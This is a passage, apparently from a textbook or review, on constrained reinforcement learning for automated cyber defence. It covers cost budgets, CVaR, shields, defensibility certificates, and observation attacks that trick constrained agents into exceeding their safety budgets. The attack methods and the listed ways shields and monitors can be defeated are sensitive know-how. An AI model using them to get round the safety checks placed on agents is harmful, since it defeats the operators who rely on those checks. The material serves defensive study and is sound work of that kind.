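A fixed daily total of 30 hours prevents this, but the attacker can then flood the defender with false alerts. With 1,000 alerts that look alike, the defender can isolate machines in only 3 per cent of cases, so the chance of isolating a real intrusion falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. If the defender allocates its hours in the order alerts arrive, the attacker can use them up before the real intrusion, as with the earlier limit of five machines an hour.

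A fixed total is usually safer because it at least limits the damage the defender itself does. The owner can reserve part of the total for the most important machines. Silva's budgets are fixed totals, and the constrained agents have a fallback for when a budget runs out.

### How agents learn to keep to a budget

The right price is rarely known in advance, so Lagrangian methods adjust it during training. After each batch of episodes, they compare the average cost Ĉ with the budget and update

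λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (Ĉ − d))

where η is a step size. Take the alert example with λ = 5 and η = 1. At a price of 5 the agent isolates every time, so Ĉ = 1 and the new price is 5 + (1 − 0.3) = 5.7. That is still below 6, so the next update gives 6.4. Now the agent stops isolating, Ĉ falls to 0, and the price drops by 0.3 a round, to 6.1 and then 5.8, when isolation starts again. Over many rounds the agent isolates about 30 per cent of the time, but in each single round it does so either always or never.

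PPO-Lagrangian applies this update to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It learns separate forecasts of reward and cost, and favours actions whose extra reward exceeds λ times their extra cost. PPO changes the policy gradually, so real agents don't flip between extremes as this one does. Their cost still tends to oscillate around the limit, according to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), so the finished agent's behaviour can depend on when training stopped.

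Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the budget into each update instead of adjusting a price. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, it chooses a change Δθ in the policy's parameters to

maximise gᵀΔθ subject to J_C(π_old) + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Here g estimates how reward responds to each parameter, and b does the same for cost. The last condition, the trust region, keeps the new policy close to the old one because the estimates are accurate only near it. H measures how far a change moves the policy, and δ is the largest move allowed. Before accepting an update, CPO checks the local estimates of reward and cost and shortens the step if they fail the check.

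In the alert example, p can serve as the only parameter. If p is 0.25 and the trust region allows a change of 0.1, CPO stops at 0.3 because the budget permits an increase of only 0.05. If training starts at p = 0.5, no single permitted step reaches 0.3, so the agent stays over budget for at least one more update. Estimates of g and b also contain sampling error, so a step that appears to satisfy the budget may exceed it.

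Trained agents do exceed their budgets, sometimes often. Tetteh and Fleming tested PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a budget of 25 for the average cost per episode. Depending on traffic and map size, agents exceeded 25 in 18 to 39 per cent of episodes and 100 in 14 to 32 per cent. A limit on the average allows occasional high-cost episodes, but in the hardest setting 31.6 per cent of episodes cost more than 100, so the average must have been above 31, which violates the constraint. This happened on scenarios from the agents' own training pool. The tests switched off the policies' randomness, which may have changed their cost.

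Silva's results in network defence are much better. Adding a Lagrangian cost and a check on the remaining budget reduced mean restores from 355 to 15.5, and the share of episodes over the limit of 50 from 100 per cent to 0.3 per cent. This shows that an agent can learn to stop restoring everything, but the result comes from three training runs in one simulator and doesn't separate the effect of the Lagrangian from that of the check, which can reject an action whatever the policy has learned.

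### What an average can hide

Silva also tested a more elaborate agent, which averaged 48.2 restores, within the budget of 50, but exceeded the budget in 13.8 per cent of its episodes. A limit on the average allows this as long as other episodes have few enough restores to compensate.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad ones directly. For a chosen fraction α, it is the average cost of the worst α of cases. Imagine two defenders that each handle 100 incidents. The steady one causes 3 hours of outage every time. The erratic one causes 1 hour in 96 incidents and 51 hours in the other four. Both average 3 hours:

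(96 × 1 + 4 × 51) / 100 = 3.

With α = 5 per cent, CVaR looks at the five worst incidents. For the steady defender it is 3 hours, and for the erratic one

(4 × 51 + 1) / 5 = 41 hours.

An ordinary percentile would be misleading here, because the erratic defender stays at or below 1 hour in 95 per cent of incidents and so looks better than the steady one.

Bates and colleagues used CVaR to examine their agents. In Yawning Titan, the best sparse reward improved both the average result and the worst 5 per cent. In MiniCAGE, the simplest reward had the lowest average number of compromised machines, but its worst 5 per cent of results averaged 3.11, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. The researchers attribute this to more frequent disruption of the operational server and think further tuning might solve it. They generally advise using sparse rewards by default, but at least in MiniCAGE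 that advice needs an exception for owners who care most about the worst results.

An owner can also set the budget on CVaR instead of the average, so that training has to reduce harm in the worst cases. Bates and colleagues consider this a promising direction for cyber defence. Silva's more elaborate agent estimated tail risk, yet exceeded its budget far more often than the simpler one. The two agents differ in several other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about CVaR itself.

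Against an attacker who can choose the situation, CVaR has the same weakness as an average taken in testing. The earlier policy, which does 1,000 points of damage in one situation out of 10,000, has a 5 per cent CVaR of only 2, because CVaR averages each disaster with 499 harmless cases.

### Safety during training and after it

The budget applies to the finished policy, so an agent may break it many times while learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that Lagrangian methods allow violations while the multiplier is still adapting. In one task from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of constrained learning, a simulated humanoid has to move without going too fast. All but one of the methods exceeded the limit during training, although all met it at the end. One method, P3O, learned fastest on average across the benchmark's tasks but also accumulated the most violations on nearly all of them.

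Violations during training harm nobody if the defender learns in a simulator. They matter if it keeps learning after it is installed, perhaps to keep up with new attackers, because its experiments then happen on the live network. Wei describes Triple-Q, an algorithm that provably learns without violating its constraints by using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. The constraint is on expected cost, however, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

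An agent can also be too pessimistic about harm. Many constrained agents rely on a safety critic, a network that estimates the future harm from each action. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) explains that raising these estimates as a precaution can make every action look about equally dangerous. The agent then can't tell which actions are safer, and learning stalls.

In one test, a simulated car had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. An unconstrained agent earned a reward of 7.51 at a cost of 10.30. A standard safety critic reduced the cost to 4.04, but the reward fell to 2.48. The proposed method makes the agent cautious mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. This agent earned 7.69 at a cost of 6.32, which is a good compromise for anyone who can accept a cost about 56% higher than the standard critic's.

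A low cost may also mean that the agent has stopped doing its job. Tetteh and Fleming added image-based feedback to PPO-Lagrangian, and in the hardest driving setting the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But the share with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2 to 28.6 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that barely moved. Similarly, a network defender that never isolates anything causes no outages, so tests need to measure security as well as cost.

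### Changing priorities after training

Budgets and rewards both require retraining when the owner's priorities change. Mujtaba and colleagues avoid this with test-time policy shaping, which leaves the trained policy alone and mixes its action probabilities with those of a second policy:

π(a | o) = (1 − w) × π_trained(a | o) + w × π_priority(a | o)

where o is what the agent observes and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If the trained policy restores the database with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.60, an equal mix does so with probability 0.31.

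The second policy favours confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). It scores each action by how much it helps the servers tied to that aim and gives the highest-scoring actions the highest probability. To test this, Mujtaba and colleagues added database, front-end and authentication servers to CAGE 2 and left them out of the reward. An adaptive version sets w to 1 when it detects that an attack has affected one of the relevant servers, and to 0 otherwise.

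The researchers compared it with reward shaping, which retrains the agent with a bonus for protecting those servers. They tested networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts and trained five agents for each test. The table shows their damage score for the added servers against an attacker that moves through the network looking for them. Lower scores are better, and the unmodified agent scores about 0.6 at every network size.

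| Hosts | Confidentiality, retrained with bonus | Confidentiality, adaptive mixing | Availability, retrained with bonus | Availability, adaptive mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 46 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 61 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

For availability, reward shaping works best on the two smaller networks but collapses on larger ones. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus becomes too rare, or too small beside the ordinary reward, for the agent to learn from it. For confidentiality, they report a similar collapse, from 0.90 to 0.06, in their alignment score, the share of steps on which the agent chooses an action that serves the aim. The damage hardly changed, though, so the retrained agent still protected the servers reasonably well while choosing far fewer approved actions.

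This makes the alignment score a weak measure of success. When policies are mixed, it mostly reflects the weight the operator chose, and is about 0.5 for an equal mix and 1.0 for the second policy alone. On the largest network, the integrity policy had a perfect alignment score but a damage score of 0.61, no better than the unmodified agent. A perfect alignment score should come with a better damage score than that, although the damage score gives confidentiality 60 per cent of the weight, which may hide some improvement in integrity.

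Mixing policies can also weaken defense elsewhere on the network. On 61 hosts, the adaptive agent for availability scored −17,074 on the ordinary CAGE reward, compared with −2,358 for the unmodified agent and −9,248 for one that only monitored. Most of the harm probably comes from the switching rule, which gives the second policy full control whenever any of the relevant servers is in trouble. An attacker who knew the rule could keep one of those servers in trouble as a distraction while attacking the rest of the network. The rule also switches a step late because it waits for visible damage.

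With a mixed policy, the operator chooses the weight and then finds out how much expected harm results, whereas with a CMDP the operator first sets how much is acceptable. Mixing also doesn't rule out any action. If the trained policy would restore the operational server with probability 0.4 at a bad moment, an equal mix still restores it with probability at least 0.2.

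## Constraints as rules that are never broken

A budget allows any action as long as the average harm stays low enough, which is too weak for some assets. If one server holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the owner probably wants the attacker never to control it, and a limit of 2 per cent of episodes would still allow that sometimes. When a rule must never be broken, an agent can't make up for breaking it by doing well elsewhere.

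### Action masks

An action mask is a list of the actions that an agent may not take at the current step. The software sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. Suppose a policy would restore the operational server with probability 0.4, analyse it with probability 0.45 and monitor the network with probability 0.15. Masking Restore raises the probability of Analyse to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 and that of Monitor to 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25.

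A hand-written mask is enough when the rule concerns only the defender's own behaviour, such as "never restore the operational server during a shift". A rule about the state of the network is harder to enforce because that state also depends on the attacker's moves. By the time the attacker is one step from the server, the defender may have no action left that keeps it out. Someone therefore has to work out which earlier mistake the mask must forbid.

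### From a rule to a table of permitted actions

A shield is a mask that software computes from a rule and a model by looking far enough ahead to avoid such traps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when something breaks the rule. A second automaton, which can be quite coarse, lists what may happen in the environment but not how likely it is.

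Combining the two automata produces a safety game. The environment picks what happens next, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The software then works backwards from the positions where the rule is broken. An earlier position is also lost if the environment is about to move and at least one of its moves leads to a lost position, or if the agent is about to move and all of its actions do. The remaining positions form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions guaranteed to keep the game inside it.

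One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The game has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacement also works on an agent that has already been trained, without any changes to the agent. Since the shield doesn't use the agent's internals, the same kind of rule check could be applied to an agent built on a language model. However, an agent whose mistakes the shield always corrects may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

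Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four small domains. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded agents earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones in all four domains, and usually learned faster because they spent less time on bad actions.

### Two hosts and a server

Hosts A and B both link to server S. On each turn the attacker can take one machine. It can take A or B from outside, but it can take S only if it already holds A or B. The defender then cleans one host or waits. The rule is that the defender must never let the attacker take S.

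A position consists of the hosts the attacker holds and the side that moves next. Working backwards gives:

| Step | Positions that become lost | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Attacker holds S | This breaks the rule |
| 1 | Attacker to move, holding A, B or both | It can take S immediately |
| 2 | Defender to move, attacker holding both A and B | Cleaning one leaves the other, which leads to a position from step 1 |
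| 3 | None | From a clean network the attacker can take only A or only B, and the defender can clean either |

The calculation stops when a step adds nothing. A clean network is safe whoever moves next. A network where the attacker has taken only A or only B is also safe if the defender moves next. If A is taken, the shield permits only cleaning A, because waiting or cleaning B leads to a position from step 1. The same goes for B. When the network is clean, the shield permits any action.

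An agent with a budget might instead leave A infected for a while if the attacker it trained against rarely moved from A to S, because the expected harm was small. The shield ignores how likely the move is.

Now let the attacker take A and B in a single turn. Steps 0 to 2 are the same, but the calculation continues:

| Step | Positions that become lost | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Attacker to move, network clean | It takes A and B together, which leads to the position from step 2 |
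| 4 | Defender to move, with the network clean or only A or only B taken | Every action hands the move to the attacker, who now wins from anywhere |

No safe position is left, so no safe defence exists and further training can't produce one. The owner has to change the network instead. Cutting the link from B to S would be enough, because the defender could then protect S by cleaning A whenever the attacker took it.

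Even in the original game, the attacker can exploit the rule by taking A on every turn, which forces the defender to clean A on every turn. If A runs the company's website and cleaning interrupts the site, it may be down for the whole attack even though S is never in danger.

### Certificates of defensibility

The two-host calculation tests the network as well as the defender. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses such games to compare network designs before anyone builds or defends them. If the starting position lies in the winning region, the defender has a strategy that keeps the rule against every attacker the game allows. Otherwise the attacker can force a violation, because in a finite safety game one side can always force a win. Hsain and Almuhammadi call the result, whichever it is, a defensibility certificate. Simulated attacks can't provide one, because a defender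 that survives one attacker may lose to another, and a defender that fails may just be badly trained.

The analyst writes a separate specification for each side. The defender's specification describes what must never happen and determines which positions are lost at step 0. The attacker's specification describes what the attacker can do, for example "it makes at most two attempts to destroy a host", and the software deletes any attacker move that would violate it. If the attacker's violations were treated as lost positions instead, the attacker could win by making a third attempt, so every position in which it moves would eventually count as lost.

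Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never shrinks the defender's winning region. On the attacker's turn, a position is lost for the defender if at least one move leads to a lost position, and deleting moves cannot create such a move. Deleting the defender's moves can shrink the region, because the defender loses when all its remaining moves lead to lost positions. An owner who adds a mask such as "never clean A during office hours" can therefore make a network impossible to defend.

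Their test network has five hosts: an internet gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Six one-way links connect them, including a forgotten VPN setting that lets an attacker go straight from the gateway to the workstation. Each host is clean, compromised, detected (compromised, with the defender aware of it), isolated or destroyed. The defender's rule is that the database and the backup are never both compromised, detected or destroyed at once, and that at least three hosts stay in operation. The number of positions is

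5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000

for the conditions of the hosts, the side to move, the defender's automaton and the attacker's automaton. In 100,000 of these the defender's rule is already broken. Working backwards adds 19,238 positions, then 6,392, 256 and 384, and leaves 23,730 safe ones. The starting position, with only the gateway compromised, is safe.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, while a shield kept both inside the winning region. They repeated this ten times for the original network and for each of four variants, and measured the average share of hosts that were clean late in training.

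| Version | Safe positions | Defender actions the shield permits | Clean hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| Almost fully connected, 13 links | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited attempts to destroy | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts must stay in operation | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

All five versions are defensible. The heavily connected network and the one without the bypass have almost the same number of safe positions and leave the defender about the same freedom, but the defender kept 22.7 per cent of hosts clean in the first and 80.7 per cent in the second. The attacker can eventually reach every host in both, so extra links mainly help it spread faster, and the certificate doesn't measure speed. Removing the bypass left the first two backward steps unchanged and reduced the number of positions only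 in the third and fourth, where the attacker needs a longer sequence of moves to force a violation.

An architect choosing between these two designs would learn little from the certificate alone. Structural measures are more informative when a change cuts off a host. Across 90 randomly generated networks, some of which had unreachable hosts, networks with denser links tended to have clearly smaller winning regions. A larger winning region can also result from a weaker guarantee, for example, when only two hosts have to keep running.

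The clean-host figures depend on how well the two programs learned, so they aren't the best results a defender could achieve. With so few positions, it should be possible to calculate the best result directly and see how much of the gap remains. The measure also counts an isolated host as not clean, even though the attacker can't spread from it.

Restricting the attacker may not help the defender while both are still learning. For more than half of training, the defender kept more hosts clean against an attacker with unlimited attempts to destroy than against one limited to two. Hsain and Almuhammadi explain that once the restricted attacker had used both attempts, half of its random exploratory moves tried to spread to new hosts, compared with a third for the unrestricted attacker. The theorem covers what a perfect defender can guarantee, so it doesn't predict results during training.

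### What the guarantee depends on

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the method, describes shielding as ensuring provable safety. The proof is about a game that models the network. It applies to the real network only if the rule covers what the owner cares about, the game includes every move the attacker can make, and the network behaves as the model predicts.

The rule in *Shielded Analysis* allows the attacker to take the database as long as the backup is sound. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's sample play, the attacker does so on its second move. This may be acceptable to an owner who wants to be able to recover the data, but not to one who wants to keep customer records secret.

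In the game, the attacker also waits for the defender to respond after every move. A real attacker with automated tools may take over several hosts before the defender acts once, and the two-host example shows that one extra move can leave the defender with no safe defence.

Models of networks go out of date, often through oversights like the forgotten VPN setting. Suppose that a third host, C, also links to S, but the administrator has left it out of the model. The attacker takes C, the shield permits the agent to wait because A and B are clean, and the attacker takes S on the next turn. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues has a further weakness here, because if the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts it as a win for the agent and the shield permits every action from then on. This makes sense mathematically, since a shield can't be designed for events that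 its model rules out, but a real system should raise an alarm and call a person.

A shield also requires the current position as input. If alerts arrive one turn late, the defender in the two-host network must act without knowing whether the attacker has just taken A or B. It can clean only one of them, so no action is certain to protect S. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them in simulated driving. Such a shield can account for everything that may have happened during the delay, but it can't guarantee safety if no single action is safe in all of those cases.

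Missed alerts cause the same problem. In the earlier example, the monitor misses 5 per cent of break-ins. If the shield treats silence as proof of a clean network and the agent waits whenever the monitor is silent, the attacker reaches S after 5 per cent of break-ins. Over 20 independent break-ins, the chance that the attacker reaches S at least once is about 64 per cent. Cleaning A or B at random during each silence halves the risk per break-in to 2.5 per cent, but the chance over 20 break-ins is still about 40 per cent. A shield that allowed for missed alerts would compute that no defence can guarantee the rule.

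Computing such a shield is also harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* presents the first shields for agents that see only part of the state. It notes that finding policies that satisfy all-or-nothing rules for such agents is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Methods based on satisfiability solvers, programs that search efficiently for solutions to logical formulas, still do well in practice.

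### Networks too large to solve

Hsain and Almuhammadi list every position, and each extra host multiplies the number of positions by five. With the same two specifications, the 13 machines of CAGE 2 would give 5¹³ × 48, or about 59 billion positions. An office with a few hundred machines is far too large for this method.

One remedy is to use a coarser model. The amount of computation needed to build the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues describe depends on the rule and the coarse model, not on the complexity of the full system. An analyst could treat fifty laptops as one group that is either clean or infected. However, this makes the shield more cautious. After the defender cleans one laptop, the model must include the possibility that another is still infected, so the shield may forbid safe actions, or the method may find no safe defence at all. The method also produces a table that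 may be too long for anyone to read, although a small decision tree can sometimes summarise it.

Another remedy is to look only a few moves ahead. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues did this for Atari games, using the game emulator to try out possible futures. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their approximate shield made the agents safer overall, but it can miss dangers further ahead than it searches. In the original *Shielded Analysis* network, a search that stopped after two backward steps would miss 640 lost positions. These are only about 2 per cent of the positions the full calculation adds, but an attacker could aim for them. Defenders also can't rewind a live network as they can an emulator, so they would need a good simulator to search in.

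### Shields that allow some risk

When disaster can't be ruled out, an owner can require its probability to stay below a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for decisions with uncertain outcomes. A common type, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Unlike a classical shield, it doesn't block an action just because it has a tiny chance of causing disaster.

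However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that δ-shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety, because checking one action at a time lets small risks build up.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee a limit on risk without interfering with some agents that already stay within it. Suppose each morning brings either a database alert or a mail alert, with equal probability. Both have a fast response that always causes an outage and a slow one that never does, and the owner accepts an outage on at most half of all mornings. An agent that uses the fast response for only one type of alert stays within the limit, but an agent that uses it for both causes an outage every morning. The shield has access only to today's alert, so it can't distinguish these agents. Permitting both fast responses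 allows the second agent to exceed the limit, while blocking either one interferes with an agent that was already within it.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the agent divide up its permitted risk in advance. The agent in the example could assign a risk of 1 to the database alert and 0 to the mail alert, which averages 0.5, and the shield would hold it to that choice. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a shield with this extra information permits no unsafe policy and still allows almost as much reward as the best safe policy earns.

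Their shield also allows for uncertainty in the probabilities. If 100 trials produce no failures, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of failure still runs up to about 3.6 per cent, falling to about 0.4 per cent after 1,000 trials without a failure. The shield uses the worst probabilities within such intervals, whereas a shield built on point estimates would treat the chance of failure as exactly zero in both cases.

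Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built on point estimates with robust shields on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of Pacman. With small or moderate samples, the point-estimate shields often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it in the tests but earned less reward until they had more data, and with very few samples the researchers sometimes couldn't construct one. They measured safety on only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to detect rare failures, so the main evidence for the robust shields is the proof.

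For network defence, the weak point of that proof is the source of its data. The intervals account for chance variation in the samples, but not for an attacker who later switches to a newer exploit.

Adaptive shields change their restrictions while the agent is running. Heck and colleagues describe one that starts strict and gradually permits more sequences of actions, provided that the total risk stays within the limit. It was much more permissive than the other safe shields in their experiments, though it may need a large record of past decisions to reach that point. Its model of the environment stays fixed, so an attacker can't loosen it by behaving harmlessly for a few weeks. That tactic could work against a shield that keeps updating its probabilities from live data, unless its owner limits how far new data can relax the rules.

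## Constraints when the attacker controls what the agent sees

An attacker can also mislead an agent after training, because the agent still chooses each action from alerts and logs. A constrained agent that has stayed within its budget for months in calm conditions may exceed it on the first day an attacker falsifies these inputs.

### What the attacker can change

In an observation attack, the attacker changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the system. Write s for the true state and ν(s) for the false version that the agent receives. The agent draws its action a from π(a | ν(s)), while the next state still follows P(s′ | s, a), because the system itself hasn't changed. Researchers usually allow only false observations that lie close to the truth:

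‖ν(s) − s‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest permitted change. Under the most common measure of distance, ε caps the change to each number in the observation.

An attacker may also interfere elsewhere:

| Attack | What changes | Example on a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The agent's input | False alerts make a healthy server look infected |
| Dynamics | How the system responds to actions | An intruder reinfects each machine soon after the defender restores it |
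| Action | The command on its way to the system | The agent orders one machine restored, and altered software restores another |
| Training data | The policy, before anyone installs it | Someone slips misleading episodes into the training set |

The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 change only the dynamics, so a good score against them is no evidence that the defender would withstand an observation attack.

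### Tempting policies

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is the basis for most later work on constraints under observation attack. It defines a policy as tempting if the policy earns more reward than any policy within the budget, so every tempting policy exceeds the budget. In the isolate-or-watch example, where the budget allows the defender to isolate in 30 per cent of alerts, any policy that isolates more often is tempting.

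When tempting policies exist, the best policy also reaches the cost limit. If it stayed below the limit, the agent could follow a tempting policy a small part of the time and earn more reward without exceeding it. Liu and colleagues prove this only for average cost and for agents that can switch between two policies. Training therefore pushes a good agent to the limit, where any increase in cost is a violation.

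They propose two attacks. The maximum-cost attack searches the permitted false observations for the one that leads the agent to the action with the highest forecast future cost. The maximum-reward attack does the same with forecast future reward. Both require copies of the agent's policy and the forecasts.

Helping an agent to earn reward sounds harmless, but once it earns more than the budget allows, it must be over budget. Suppose false signals raise the isolation rate from 30 to 60 per cent. Then

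average reward = 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6, and average outage = 0.6 hours.

An operator who watches only the reward sees it improve from 5.8 to 7.6, while outage runs at twice its budget of 0.3 hours. The attacker can do this to the defender that distinguishes strong alerts from weak ones and isolates in 60 per cent of the strong half. Making every weak alert look strong doubles the isolation rate and raises the reward from 6.7 to 7.6.

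Measuring outage directly would reveal the attack, as long as the measurement doesn't come from the same falsified alerts. It wouldn't reveal the opposite attack, in which the intruder makes every alert look weak, because the defender then isolates nothing, outage falls to zero and the agent satisfies its constraint.

### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected cost under attack. For an agent whose normal cost is within a budget d, it is

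d + 2LεC × (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here C is the largest cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest chance, from any state, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. L measures how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its observation, so Lε is the most probability the attacker can shift between actions in one step.

With Lε = 0.01, C = 1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula allows about 2.5 of extra cost, out of a possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99, it allows about 983, although an agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would only reach 100. The bound is therefore useless as a guarantee over long periods. It is more helpful as a guide for designers, because it is lower for policies that respond gradually to changes in their input and keep well away from dangerous states.

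### Tests on simulated robots

To test the attacks, Liu and colleagues trained constrained agents with PPO-Lagrangian to control simulated cars, drones and ant-like robots. In the Run tasks, the agents had to go fast without crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond the safe area. Each figure below is an average over five trained agents, each run for 50 episodes.

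| Task | Reward, calm | Reward, attacked | Cost, calm | Cost, attacked | Reward after adversarial training, calm | Cost after adversarial training, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184.1 | 506 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 263 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 120.7 | 615 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89.2 | 270 | 9.0 |
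| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 310 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 122 | 9.0 |

The table shows the maximum-reward attack, with ε = 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. It raised cost in every task but raised reward in only four of the six. In Drone-Circle, reward fell by more than 80 per cent, which any operator would notice. One possible reason is that the attack relies on forecasts that assume the agent will see correctly from the next step onwards, which can lead to poor choices when the deception continues.

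The choice of attack also matters for testing. The standard attack on ordinary agents changes the action probabilities as much as possible. It lowered reward but often failed to raise cost, and in Car-Circle it raised cost less than random noise did. An improved version, which was applied only near danger, still produced a cost of only 3.7 in Car-Run. A company that tested with only these attacks could easily mistake an unsafe agent for a safe one.

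Adversarial training puts the attack into the training loop. The agent acts on falsified observations, the Lagrangian method updates the policy from the resulting reward and cost, and the attacker then adapts to the new policy. Liu and colleagues increased ε gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can stop the agent from exploring. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which attacks that are too strong can make a task unsolvable, but the agent learns little from attacks that are too weak.

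The agents in the last two columns trained against the maximum-cost attack, so the maximum-reward attack was partly new to them. Their costs were far lower than before in most tasks. But their reward without an attack fell by 10 to 56 per cent, and a network defender with a similar loss would probably miss more intrusions on ordinary days.

### Newer attacks on the same defence

If an agent stays within budget against the true maximum-cost attack, it stays within budget against every observation attack of the same size. In practice, training uses an approximate attacker, and later researchers have found stronger ones.

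In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks whose false signals build on one another from step to step. Against agents trained on the maximum-cost attack, the new attack raised the cost from 8.6 to 25.3 in one task with a rolling ball and from 4.6 to 29.3 in another. In two car tasks it did no better than the old attack. The researchers' own defence reduced the cost under the new attack to 3.8 and 1.6 in the ball tasks, but under the maximum-cost attack it led to a higher cost than the older defence in all four tasks. Similarly, retraining Go programs mainly helped against the attacks used in the retraining.

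Keeping the agent's policy secret may not help much. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the agent's parameters or forecasts. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. In a driving simulator, the attack raised average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack also made a small physical robot leave its track in 17 of 19 runs. Random noise of the same size never did, but it was tested in only five runs.

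Fan and colleagues then attacked defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The figures are average costs.

| Agent | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training on the maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Best smoothness penalty | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

In line with the bound, a smoothness penalty discourages the agent from acting very differently on similar observations. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it did much better than adversarial training, but on Drone-Run the calm reward fell from 1,137 to 553. Liu and colleagues had found that smoothness penalties often failed where adversarial training worked. The comparison isn't settled, because Fan and colleagues allowed changes of 0.10, two to four times the sizes that Liu and colleagues reported, and tested one saved policy for each combination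 of task and defence.

A simpler protection is to leave part of the budget unused. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the slower cars had no violations at ε = 0.10 or below. In the alert example, an owner could train the defender to a budget of 0.15 hours when the real limit is 0.3. An attacker who doubled the isolation rate would then only bring outage up to the limit. The smaller budget lowers calm reward by 0.9 points per alert, from 5.8 to 4.9.

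### Worst cases over the dynamics

When an attacker changes how the network responds, the agent sees correctly but plans with the wrong odds. A robust constrained problem deals with this by replacing the single transition function P with an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent must

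maximise min over P of J_R(π, P), subject to max over P of J_C(π, P) ≤ d.

Suppose reconnecting an isolated machine can take from 1 to 1.5 hours. A robust defender plans for 1.5 hours, so it isolates in 0.3 / 1.5 = 20 per cent of alerts and earns 5.2 points instead of 5.8. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) mentions the criticism that robust problems are too restrictive. It also mentions an alternative, the chance constraint, which has to hold only with a chosen probability. A chance constraint suits ordinary uncertainty better than it suits an attacker who can bring about the unlikely case.

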